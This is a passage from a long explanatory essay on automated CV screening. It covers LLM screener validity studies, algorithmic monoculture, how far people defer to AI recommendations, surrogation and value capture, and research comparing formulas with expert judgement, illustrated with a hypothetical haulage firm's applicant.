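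Exploration also suits large employers better than small ones. The Fortune 500 firm could apply what it learned to thousands of later applicants. A haulage firm that hires one planner every few years loses as much from an unsuccessful interview but has few chances to use what it learned.

### Being hired is also a proxy

Yield measures how well a model finds people the firm will hire, and the firm's interviewers make that decision. They graded candidates on technical and communication skills, but also on cultural fit. If they tend to turn down good people with military backgrounds, a model trained on their decisions will learn to give such candidates low scores. Exploration would then give the model more data that reflects the interviewers' prejudice. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and present their results as a test of whether the models improve decisions by the firm's own standard.

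The choice between similar labels can also affect who is selected. The yield measure counts a strong candidate who declines an offer as a failure. When Li and colleagues trained the models to predict offers instead, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell to less than 2% under the standard model and was about 15% under the exploring one. The exploring model still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the label.

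Performance ratings would be a better label, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had one. Among employees with ratings, those with high model scores tended to do somewhat better, though not every correlation was statistically significant. Those whom recruiters had been most likely to interview did no better than the others, and perhaps worse. These results give no sign that recruiters were sacrificing yield to find better workers. However, the ratings cover only people who had already passed the interviews, so they can't show how the rejected applicants would have performed.

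### Language models as screeners

An employer can now give a general-purpose language model a job description and a CV and ask whether the two match. The model needs no record of the firm's past hires, so it doesn't matter how many convoy planners the firm has interviewed. It has also been trained on enough text about armies that it may recognise what Keane did. But the employer still needs to know whether the model picks the right people.

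Past hiring decisions are a poor test of how well a learned score judges candidates with few precedents. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared language models with a scoring model sold by their employer, Eightfold, on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They counted an answer as correct if it matched whether the candidate had succeeded, for instance by getting an on-site interview, an offer or the job. Given one successful and one unsuccessful candidate, Eightfold's model ranked the successful one higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language model. The company was testing its own product, and even if the figures are right, they measure only agreement with employers' past choices.

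Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided this by creating pairs of CVs in which one candidate was better by design. They collected 186 job descriptions and generated a CV for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made worse versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and better versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications. Nine language models compared the CVs in pairs and could decline to choose.

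When the CVs differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one at least 98% of the time. When they differed by only one, GPT-5 was right 83% or 90% of the time, depending on which model had written the CVs, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 87% or 93%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, was right 50% or 59% of the time. Newer and larger models generally did better, so models released since may improve on these figures.

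For the typical model, 93% of errors were failures to choose between the candidates, and only 7% were choices of the worse candidate. The harm depends on what the employer does with these ties. Having a person review them takes some time, but if the software breaks them at random, the better candidate loses half of them.

Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, rewording the CVs and adding details to suggest a different race or gender. Most models chose one of the two in more than 10% of these pairs, sometimes giving invented reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar. The models' average accuracy at picking the better candidate was 9 percentage points lower on real CVs from a Reddit forum, edited in the same way, than on the artificial CVs.

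Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used the same approach to examine how the form of the question affects the answer. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a CV that met every requirement and assumed that a screener should shortlist it. They then made 14 variants of each CV by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 CVs. Four open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, assessed every CV 20 times. The table gives the share of the 14 jobs in which removing qualifications had the expected effect.

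| Model | Shortlisted less often after losing one | Shortlisted less often after losing three | Lower score out of 100 after losing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 100% |

The scores responded to missing qualifications much more reliably than the yes-or-no answers did. MiniMax-M3, for example, gave a qualified software engineer's CV an average of 72 points, and 59.5 after three required qualifications were removed, but it shortlisted both versions every time.

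Roy and colleagues don't report how often the models shortlisted the fully qualified CVs. But adding preferred qualifications made DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlist the CV more often in four of the 14 jobs, and MiniMax-M3 in two. The rate couldn't have risen if the model had already shortlisted the CV every time, which implies that in at least those jobs, the model sometimes rejected an applicant who met every requirement.

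Using scores instead requires choosing a cut-off. The cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. An applicant with 60 points would therefore pass with two of the models and fail with the others. When the models compared two CVs instead, the order affected their choices. All four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first.

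The answer key here is also in some doubt. Experts who compared the original CVs with the edited ones agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible. Both studies also make the comparison easier than many real ones, since the better candidate has everything the other has and something more. Keane has four years of convoy planning and no civilian post, while another applicant may have the civilian post and less experience. Her case would depend on whether a model can recognise that experience from one career meets a requirement written for another, which neither study tests.

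### When many employers use the same score

A candidate rejected by one firm can usually apply to another. Suppose ten haulage firms each use a filter that rejects 23 of the same 40 capable people. If the filters make unrelated errors, a capable person's chance of rejection by all ten is 0.575¹⁰, or 0.4%, so almost everyone passes at least one. If the firms all use the same score and cut-off, all ten reject the same 23 people. The filters make 230 false rejections in both cases, and each firm's shortlist is just as good, but with a shared score, more than half of the capable people are rejected by every firm. Researchers call this reliance on a shared algorithm *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that all grow the same crop.

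Real employers are somewhere between these extremes. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that 60% of Fortune 100 firms worked with a single hiring-analytics company, HireVue. These firms may not all have used the same score, since customers can buy different products and choose their own settings. But models from separate suppliers may still make related errors, because models trained on similar careers may all have few examples of convoy planners. Language models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. Castleman and colleagues report that 12% to 13% of errors were common to more than half of their nine models.

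Employers who share a score also lose a way of finding out that it is wrong. If a competitor with a different filter hires Keane and runs fuller lorries, the haulage manager may hear about it and question his own filter. If the competitor uses the same score, Keane gets no interview there either, and no employer gets the evidence that would correct the score.

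## How a metric displaces judgement inside an organisation

A manager may be willing to overrule the filter and still never do it. He may not see the rejected candidate. He may see the candidate's score before forming his own view, and go along with it. Or he may have come to treat the measured quantity as the thing he originally wanted. These problems need different remedies. For example, sending the manager more rejected CVs does little good if each has a low score at the top and he trusts the score.

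### Rejections that nobody reads

The haulage firm's manager notices some of the filter's errors, because 33 of the 50 CVs he reads come from people who couldn't do the job, and reading them wastes his time. Suppose he complains and the supplier halves the shortlist to 25. In the bell-curve model, with a correlation that fits this filter, the share of capable people on the list rises from 34% to about 42%. The manager is satisfied, but the filter now rejects about 29 capable people instead of 23, and he has no way of noticing the extra six.

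In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review, according to Kyra Wilson, a researcher quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). It is less clear how thorough that review is. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 American recruiters who use generative AI, most of whom felt that they controlled the hiring decisions. Yet one said that she doesn't have to double-check whom her filter removes, because she trusts it. Another "almost blindly" advances the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent approves. She still feels in control because she is responsible for the result and the software does what she tells it.

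Even when a candidate gets through, the hiring manager may see only a summary of the interview. Some of the recruiters used AI to write the interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise the interviews. One recruiter puts the summaries in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. The full transcripts are available, but he said people very rarely look at them. If a summary of Keane's interview left out the convoys, a manager could read her file carefully and still miss the main reason to hire her.

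These interviews show that such habits exist, but not how common they are, because only 19 of the 560 people approached on LinkedIn took part. Nobody checked how many good candidates the recruiters' tools had removed.

### Following a recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how far people defer to biased hiring recommendations. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online panel. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to pick three people for interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

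Participants chose once without help and three times with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set the recommendations themselves, with different amounts of racial bias. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs. "Favouring" white candidates means picking both of them and only one of the other two.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
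|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| The others only | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted extremely biased ones only a little. The recommendations also swayed those who called them poor. When the AI recommended no white candidates for a well-paid job, participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no advice.

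The four main candidates were equally qualified, so participants gave up nothing by taking the advice. Using a recommendation to break a tie is reasonable if you have no cause to suspect it. The experiment shows that a biased recommendation can bias the person making the choice, but not that people would follow one if it meant rejecting a clearly better candidate. In 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, which suggests that people don't always read carefully in four minutes. The researchers excluded those trials.

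Professionals with more information were much less obedient. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, and participants earned more if the person they chose had done well. Some participants had advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, others from one that ignored both, and the researchers told them which.

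Participants followed both kinds of AI about equally, but only weakly. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following its grades. But this weak influence still changed the overall result. Participants tended to favour women without AI, but favoured men when they used the AI that preferred men.

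The two experiments' results probably differ so much because participants had different information to work with. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and participants saw the AI's grade for each of these, so they had their own reasons to disagree. In the American experiment, the recommendation was often the only difference between four similar CVs.

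Rates of agreement can also overstate a tool's influence on decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, whereas participants in a laboratory study changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. The 70% may consist mostly of decisions the judges would have made without the tool, while the 7% includes only changed predictions.

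*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective American university. Two equally accurate models scored 19,545 applications from 1 to 10, and gave different scores to more than 70% of the applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Applicants whose higher score was shown were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. The experiment compares one score with another, so it doesn't show how the officers would have decided with no score. But it is good evidence that experts can give a score little weight when they have the whole file and the score doesn't rule anyone out.

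### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

None of these experiments used scores known to be wrong, but a fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

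The county later discovered that the tool had misread some records, often as zeros, so screeners had seen some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done in 11,802 cases from before and after the tool arrived.

The screeners paid attention to the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged, and afterwards 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly, as they investigated 66% of flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest.

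They went along with more than half of the mistaken flags, but many of the errors were small, and a family that scored 18 instead of 17 may well have needed a visit. "Mistaken" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the tool should have produced, so these cases don't show whether overriding a correctly calculated score improves the outcome.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the screeners did so well, though they couldn't test their explanations. The screeners had heard the call, and they had time to look up the family's records themselves, including entries that the tool had misread. Their earlier training had also given them experience of judging cases from the records without a score. Wilson's participants had none of these advantages. They had a few minutes with the CVs and no other source to check.

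A careful screener could also catch the hotline's error, because anyone who saw three earlier investigations in the file would know that a low score must be wrong. A reviewer at the haulage firm could not tell from its files that Keane's score is too low, because they don't explain what an army convoy planner does. Screeners also dealt with every call, whatever its score, whereas the firm's filter removes 350 applicants before the manager starts reading. The hotline is therefore encouraging evidence about whether people defer to scores, but it has no bearing on rejections that nobody sees.

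Fewer people may also have experience of working without the tool. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, particularly junior ones, were losing skills as they relied more on AI. A recruiter who has never read unsorted CVs has less basis for questioning a score.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

A manager who judges CV screening by the hours it saves can see nothing wrong with it, even when he has every rejected CV and plenty of time to read them. Accounting researchers call one version of this *surrogation*, which means losing sight of what a measure stands for and acting as if the measure were the goal. For example, a manager asked to improve customer satisfaction may start to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

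Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler introduced the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012) for treating a measure as if it were the strategy it represents. In their experiments, people making business decisions tended to choose whatever raised the measure, even when another choice would have served the strategy better. Tying pay to the measure strengthened this tendency. But it persisted without the incentive, and even when raising the measure cost participants money, so the desire for higher pay alone does not explain it. Paying people on several measures of the same strategy reduced the effect compared with paying them on one.

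The researchers think people replace a hard question, such as "Is our screening any good?", with an easier one without noticing. They might ask "How many hours did it save?" instead, because the answer is in the monthly report. A later experiment by Black, Meservy and colleagues (2021) found that giving managers a measure can be enough to cause this, even without a pay incentive. The haulage firm's personnel officer might therefore treat hours saved as if they showed how good the screening was, even if nobody offered her a bonus.

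Some fairly simple remedies have worked in experiments. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found less surrogation among managers who had helped to choose the strategy, though only taking part in the discussion didn't have the same effect. Bentley (2019) found less of it when people could explain their decisions in writing. A firm could ask its recruiters to report how long a shortlist took and explain in a sentence or two why it suits the job.

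Real cases are harder to interpret. Harris and Tayler (2019) blame surrogation for the scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers and measured them by how many products each customer held. But staff under pressure to meet sales targets may have known that fake accounts didn't build relationships. Their behaviour would then be an example of Kerr's folly, in which people do what the firm rewards, even if they don't confuse the metric with the goal.

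Some executives encourage surrogation on purpose. In a study of 27 managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton found that senior executives designed their dashboards so that the managers below them would concentrate on the figures. This can make sense when someone only has to apply a measure, as a clerk can check certificates without knowing what makes a good planner. It is riskier when the clerk is also expected to notice that the measure has stopped working.

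### Coming to value the measure itself

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people come to replace their own values with simpler ones. A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words. She then joins an institution, or starts using a device, that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and she begins to base her decisions on that instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count, or a student who wanted a law school that suited her ends up wanting the highest-ranked one.

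Nguyen objects that someone who adopts an institution's measure as her own value lets the institution decide what matters to her. The institution designs the measure so that many people can use it and compare the results, which means leaving out whatever depends on one person's situation. The measure is therefore unlikely to fit her life or her job as well as a value she had worked out for herself.

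Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure represents, whereas value capture is a change in what a person cares about. The two can look identical to an observer, and both can look like ordinary self-interest. Suppose three recruiters approve the same fast, strict filter, and the firm tells each of them that the filter rejected 23 capable people.

| Recruiter | Did she think fast hiring was good hiring? | Does she still want good hires? | What might change her mind |
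|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the bonus | No | Yes | A different bonus |
| Has surrogated | Yes | Yes | Evidence that the two have come apart |
| Has undergone value capture | Not necessarily | Much less than she wants speed | Thinking again about what the job is for |

Only the recruiter who has surrogated is surprised by the figure of 23. The recruiter who wants the bonus already suspected something of the kind, and the one whose values have changed accepts the figure and asks how quickly the firm filled the post. Real people will often be a mixture of the three, but the distinction matters to a firm choosing a remedy, because better information helps only if the problem is a mistaken belief.

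### A recruiter who approves every rejection

Suppose the haulage firm employs a recruiter whose bonus depends on how quickly she fills posts. She reviews the 350 rejected applicants, including Keane, and sincerely approves every rejection. If hers is the considered judgement that counts, the filter no longer seems to diverge from it.

But her approval may be sincere without being carefully considered. Going down a list of names and scores is a choice made in practice, like the manager's twenty-second glance at the end of the fourth day. To learn her considered judgement, the firm would have to give her half an hour with Keane's record and explain what a convoy planner does. If she then wanted to interview Keane, her considered judgement had differed from the score all along, and her approval had hidden the difference.

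Suppose the recruiter has the facts and the half hour, and still says no. If the firm loses a customer every week it has no planner, she may have good reason to value speed, and a manager might agree with her. But it also matters whose judgement counts. The recruiter is responsible for filling the post, while the operations manager is responsible for full lorries and has to work with whoever she finds. The filter can therefore match her considered judgement but not his, and a firm that asks only her has changed the standard.

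The case is hardest when the manager has changed too. After three years of monthly reports, he cares more about hours saved than about planners, and no amount of time or information would change his mind. By the definition used here, the filter and the standard then do not diverge, because the standard has moved to match the filter.

The manager may have a good reason for changing his aim. He may have learned that an average planner becomes a good one within a few months, so that careful selection matters less than he had thought. The firm can ask what changed his mind, since a fact about planners is a reason to revise the target and long exposure to a monthly figure is not. If the firm wrote down what it wanted before it installed the filter, the manager has to explain the change and can't just forget that it happened. If he understands the change and endorses it, the definition gives no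 further ground for complaint. Objections would have to come from people with other interests, such as the firm's owners, its drivers or Keane.

### What a reviewer needs

Putting a person in charge of the filter's decisions doesn't guarantee that the person will review them. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which discusses the experiment with biased recommendations, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough for this reason.

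The reviewer must see the applications themselves, not just scores or summaries, for rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. She should probably reach a view before she sees the score. She also needs a way to find out what the CV doesn't explain, which in Keane's case means a telephone call.

Reviewing candidates takes time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that recruiters' lists of candidates on a Danish recruitment platform were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone, and that more deliberation made them fairer still. Reading all 350 rejected CVs at the haulage firm would take 35 hours, exactly the time the filter saves, so a reviewer there can read only some of them. She still needs the full six minutes for each CV she reads, and longer for the puzzling ones.

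She needs the authority both to reverse a rejection and to get the rule changed. If she reverses Keane's rejection but can't change the filter, it will reject the next convoy planner too. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing both. A firm that wants its recruiters to question the filter will have to tell them to do so and on what grounds.

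The recruiter must also be able to override the software without being penalised. If her bonus depends on speed, every hour she spends on rejected CVs puts it at risk. She is also more likely to be blamed for a bad hire than for missing a good candidate. If she puts Keane forward and Keane turns out badly, everyone will know she overruled the software, but if she lets the rejection stand, nobody will connect her with a planner the firm didn't hire. The firm can leave review time out of her speed target and judge her overrides as a group, by the reasons she had when she made them. The hotline required a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case, which put the burden on anyone who disagreed with a high score. The haulage firm could do the opposite and let her send any rejected candidate to interview without asking permission.

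## Whether the managers' judgement was better

Paying someone to reconsider rejected candidates makes sense only if her judgement is better than the score. The fourth premise assumes that where the two differ, the considered judgement is the better guide to the target. Seventy years of research seems to contradict this, but most of it tests the choices people make in practice and counts a choice as wrong whenever it conflicts with a recorded outcome.

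### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about twenty studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same things, such as students' grades or whether parolees would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

Later reviews covered many more studies and found a smaller advantage for formulas. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) analysed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to a half of the studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close. If experts did clearly better in even 6% of studies, a survey by Hastie and Dawes, quoted by Li and colleagues, goes too far in concluding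 that expert judgements are "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule".

The gap is wider in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared using a formula to combine information about applicants, such as test results and interview ratings, with having experts combine the same information in their heads. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, and the experts' had one of 0.28. In the bell-curve model, hiring the top 10% would give a mean target value of 0.77 with the formula and 0.49 with the experts.

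These studies are about how to combine information, not who should collect it. The formula uses interview ratings, which are themselves human judgements. The results therefore support having the haulage manager rate each applicant on a few points and then adding up his ratings by a fixed rule, but not using a filter that rejects 350 people without asking him anything.

### Inconsistent judges

One reason people lose to formulas is that they don't apply their own standards consistently. Suppose the manager's settled view of a CV has a correlation of 0.5 with the target. His actual rating also depends on his mood, the time of day and the CV he has just read, and these vary as much as his settled view does. The correlation between his rating and the target is then

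0.5 / √2 = 0.35

A formula that copied the manager's settled view and left out his mood would be more accurate than he is, even though it uses no information he lacks. He could recover some of the lost accuracy by rating every CV on two separate days and averaging the ratings, which would raise the correlation to 0.5/√1.5, or 0.41.

Recruiters often work in conditions that make this kind of noise likely. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV, so it is realistic that the tired manager would have given Keane twenty seconds.

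Interviews have the same problem. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews for jobs in programming, web design and content creation. The recruiters' scores, and how well those scores predicted later employment, varied over the working day. Their marks for each later answer also correlated at more than 0.80 with their mark for the first, while the AI's marks for different answers correlated at about 0.5. Avery and colleagues take this as a sign that recruiters anchored on the first answer. But the recruiters' later marks correlated just as strongly with one another, so a general impression of the candidate would explain the pattern equally well.

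### Recruiters who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines what happened when recruiters overruled a test score at 15 firms hiring for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The firms had good reason to care how long people stayed, because new hires got several weeks of paid training and half of the workers who left did so within about 99 days. Once a site adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer.

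An "exception" means hiring someone with a lower rating while passing over someone with a higher one. Suppose a recruiter has two posts, four green applicants and four yellow ones. If he hires one of each, he has passed over three greens for one yellow, which makes three exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made eight, the most possible, so his exception rate is 3/8, or 38%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

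Among 445 recruiters, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner, even compared with colleagues at the same site who had similar applicants. If recruiters overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

The data doesn't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only the cases with enough green applicants for every post. They also compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same recruiter passed over and hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, but that difference could be due to chance.

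### A program that overruled recruiters

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) tested a program on the haulage firm's task, screening CVs, and gave it no information that the recruiters lacked. A large company trained the program on past applications for software engineering jobs to predict who would get an offer. Over about a year, the program scored some 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Each of the 800 was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to get an interview automatically or to go through the company's recruiters as usual. The recruiters and interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

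The recruiters would have interviewed some of the 800 anyway, so Cowgill had to isolate the candidates whom only the program selected. To use invented figures, suppose all 400 people in the automatic group get interviews and 120 get offers. The recruiters interview 200 of the other 400, and 70 get offers. The program's 200 extra interviews produced 50 extra offers, so candidates whom the recruiters would have rejected get offers 25% of the time.

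In the experiment, candidates whom only the program selected were 14% more likely to get an offer than those whom both the program and the recruiters selected. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired. The gains came from people without the usual credentials, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants with no referral or previous job. *Hiring as Exploration* also found that the recruiters' choices did much worse than the models'.

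Cowgill argues that the old recruiters' inconsistency made this possible. A program can't learn how applicants from an unfamiliar college would do if recruiters turn them all down, but it can if recruiters let a few through on good days. By this argument, a program can correct a bias only if earlier recruiters didn't apply it every time. Replacing recruiters with a consistent program removes that variation, so later programs will have less to learn from unless the firm deliberately experiments.

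Cowgill's program also didn't reject anyone. The roughly 39,000 applicants below its threshold went to the recruiters as before. The experiment is strong evidence that a score can help find good people whom recruiters miss, but the haulage firm uses its score to reject people without anyone reading their applications, which the experiment didn't test.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now expect him to stay at home. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data.

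Meehl meant this as a narrow exception. A broken leg is easy to verify, it almost always keeps people at home, and anyone can see why it matters. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many.

Keane's convoy planning is like a broken leg in that it is rare in the firm's data and the manager can check it with a telephone call, but it is less conclusive, because it doesn't guarantee that she would plan well for a haulage firm. The best argument for overruling the score is that it wrongly treats her as someone who has never planned transport. The manager can correct that error without claiming to be a good judge of people.

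A poor average can hide good exceptions like this. Suppose a manager overrules a test ten times. Three of his exceptions rest on a fact he has checked, and each gains the firm 60 days of employment. The other seven rest on a feeling about the candidate, and each loses 40 days. The net loss is 100 days, so Hoffman and colleagues' method would correctly count him as worse than a colleague who never overrules the test. Forbidding all exceptions would avoid that loss, but allowing only those based on a checked fact would gain the firm 180 days.

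### Do the scores work on their own terms?

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan's *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) challenges the case for replacing human judgement with software. "Predictive optimisation" is their name for using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then making decisions about them on that basis. Its defenders say that it is accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues describe seven recurring flaws, look for them in eight real applications, and argue that they undermine those claims. Two of the flaws already apply to the haulage firm: labels don't match the target, and people adapt to the rule. Two others are that much of what happens to people is hard for anyone to predict, and that a proper appeals process uses up the time the software was supposed to save.

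The interview data supports their doubts about prediction. When an applicant's AI score was one standard deviation higher, their chance of having a new job or role a year later was about 51% instead of 44%. The score explained only 2% of the variation in that outcome, so a firm that used it to reject people would make many mistakes. But the recruiters' scores explained only 0.6%, and they barely improved the prediction once the AI's score was known.

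Wang and colleagues give firms good reason to distrust a strict cut-off, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use one. But their argument doesn't show that a manager would do better. If the cut-off and the manager are both poor at telling applicants apart, the firm might do best to interview more people.

### When the metric leaves out the manager's reason

All of these comparisons need an outcome to score people on, and a manager who cares about something else will look mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues' own model shows the difficulty. A recruiter's satisfaction with a hire is

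U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else the recruiter likes about the person, and k is how much weight he gives it. The model assumes that b is worth nothing to the firm. It might be a shared hobby, for instance, or a mistaken impression from the interview.

Suppose instead that b is the drivers' trust. The haulage manager has one applicant who will probably stay 30 months and another who will probably stay 26 but whom the drivers would trust far more, and he hires the second. In a study of tenure, his choice would appear as a loss of four months, just as it would if he had hired her because they both play squash.

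Hoffman and colleagues tested one version of this objection, that recruiters may have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. They had figures for output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Recruiters who made more exceptions didn't hire noticeably faster people. For a recruiter with an exception rate one standard deviation higher, the plausible range for the difference in output per hour ran from 6.4% of a standard deviation worse to 1.7% of a standard deviation better. This all but rules out speed as the hidden reason. Courtesy and care remain untested, but the workers did one simple task alone, so there was probably not much else for a recruiter to value. A planner's job is more complex, and Hoffman and colleagues say that a manager's private information may be worth more in complex jobs.

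*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg and colleagues, studied bail decisions in New York City. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, a problem called selective labels, so the researchers compared judges who differed in leniency. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80. The researchers had a program choose 10 more defendants to jail from the lenient judges' 90. That left 80 people whose behaviour was on record, to compare with the stricter judges' 80. The comparison is fair as long as the courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. In the researchers' simulations, the program could cut crime, which here includes failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

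The judges might have had aims that the program left out, called omitted payoffs. State law narrowed the possibilities by requiring judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers also checked whether the program's gains worsened something else that judges might care about. They found that every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall while racial disparities in jailing also shrank.

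They also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions, and found that following its predictions would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. When judges departed from their usual practice, they were apparently being inconsistent rather than insightful. But the result would look the same if a judge had released a risky defendant because he was the only person looking after a small child, and the court data wouldn't show that reason.

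| Study | Main outcome | Also checked | Reasons it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Time in the job | Output per hour | Courtesy, care |
| Cowgill | Passing the interviews | Accepting the offer, productivity | Help given to colleagues |
| Avery and colleagues | New job or role within a year | Leaving unemployment, seniority | Suitability for this employer |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Crime and missed court dates | Violent crime, race | A defendant's family circumstances |

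The outcome that Avery and colleagues use has another weakness. Most Fortune 100 companies use the AI tool in the study, so some applicants may have found jobs because the same tool also rated them highly for another employer.

None of this shows that the recruiters and judges in the four studies were right. Good reasons could explain every result only if they happened to conflict with tenure, interview results, productivity and crime, and never showed up in any of the other outcomes. Error is more likely. For an individual override, however, the outcome data can't show whether the reason was good. A firm can find out more by having the manager write down his reason when he makes the exception. If he hired someone because he thought the drivers would trust her, the firm can ask the drivers a year later.

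### The prejudiced manager

A metric sometimes replaces a bad judgement. Suppose the haulage manager knows everything about Keane's career, spends half an hour considering it, and still turns her down because he doesn't want a woman in charge of the drivers. A filter that passes her gives the right result, even though it differs from his considered judgement.

The manager's past decisions are no better as a standard, because a filter tested against them would be marked wrong for passing any capable woman he had rejected. A disagreement between the two therefore shows only that somebody should review the case. To judge which was wrong, the reviewer needs to know the reasons for each decision and, if possible, how the person does in the job.

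In the study by Avery and colleagues, men made up 63% of the applicants recruiters marked highest and 42% of the AI's top tenth. The recruiters may have been prejudiced against women, the AI may have favoured women, or both. The AI's scores predicted employment about equally well for men and women, but this concerns the ranking within each sex, so it doesn't show whether the AI places one sex too high.

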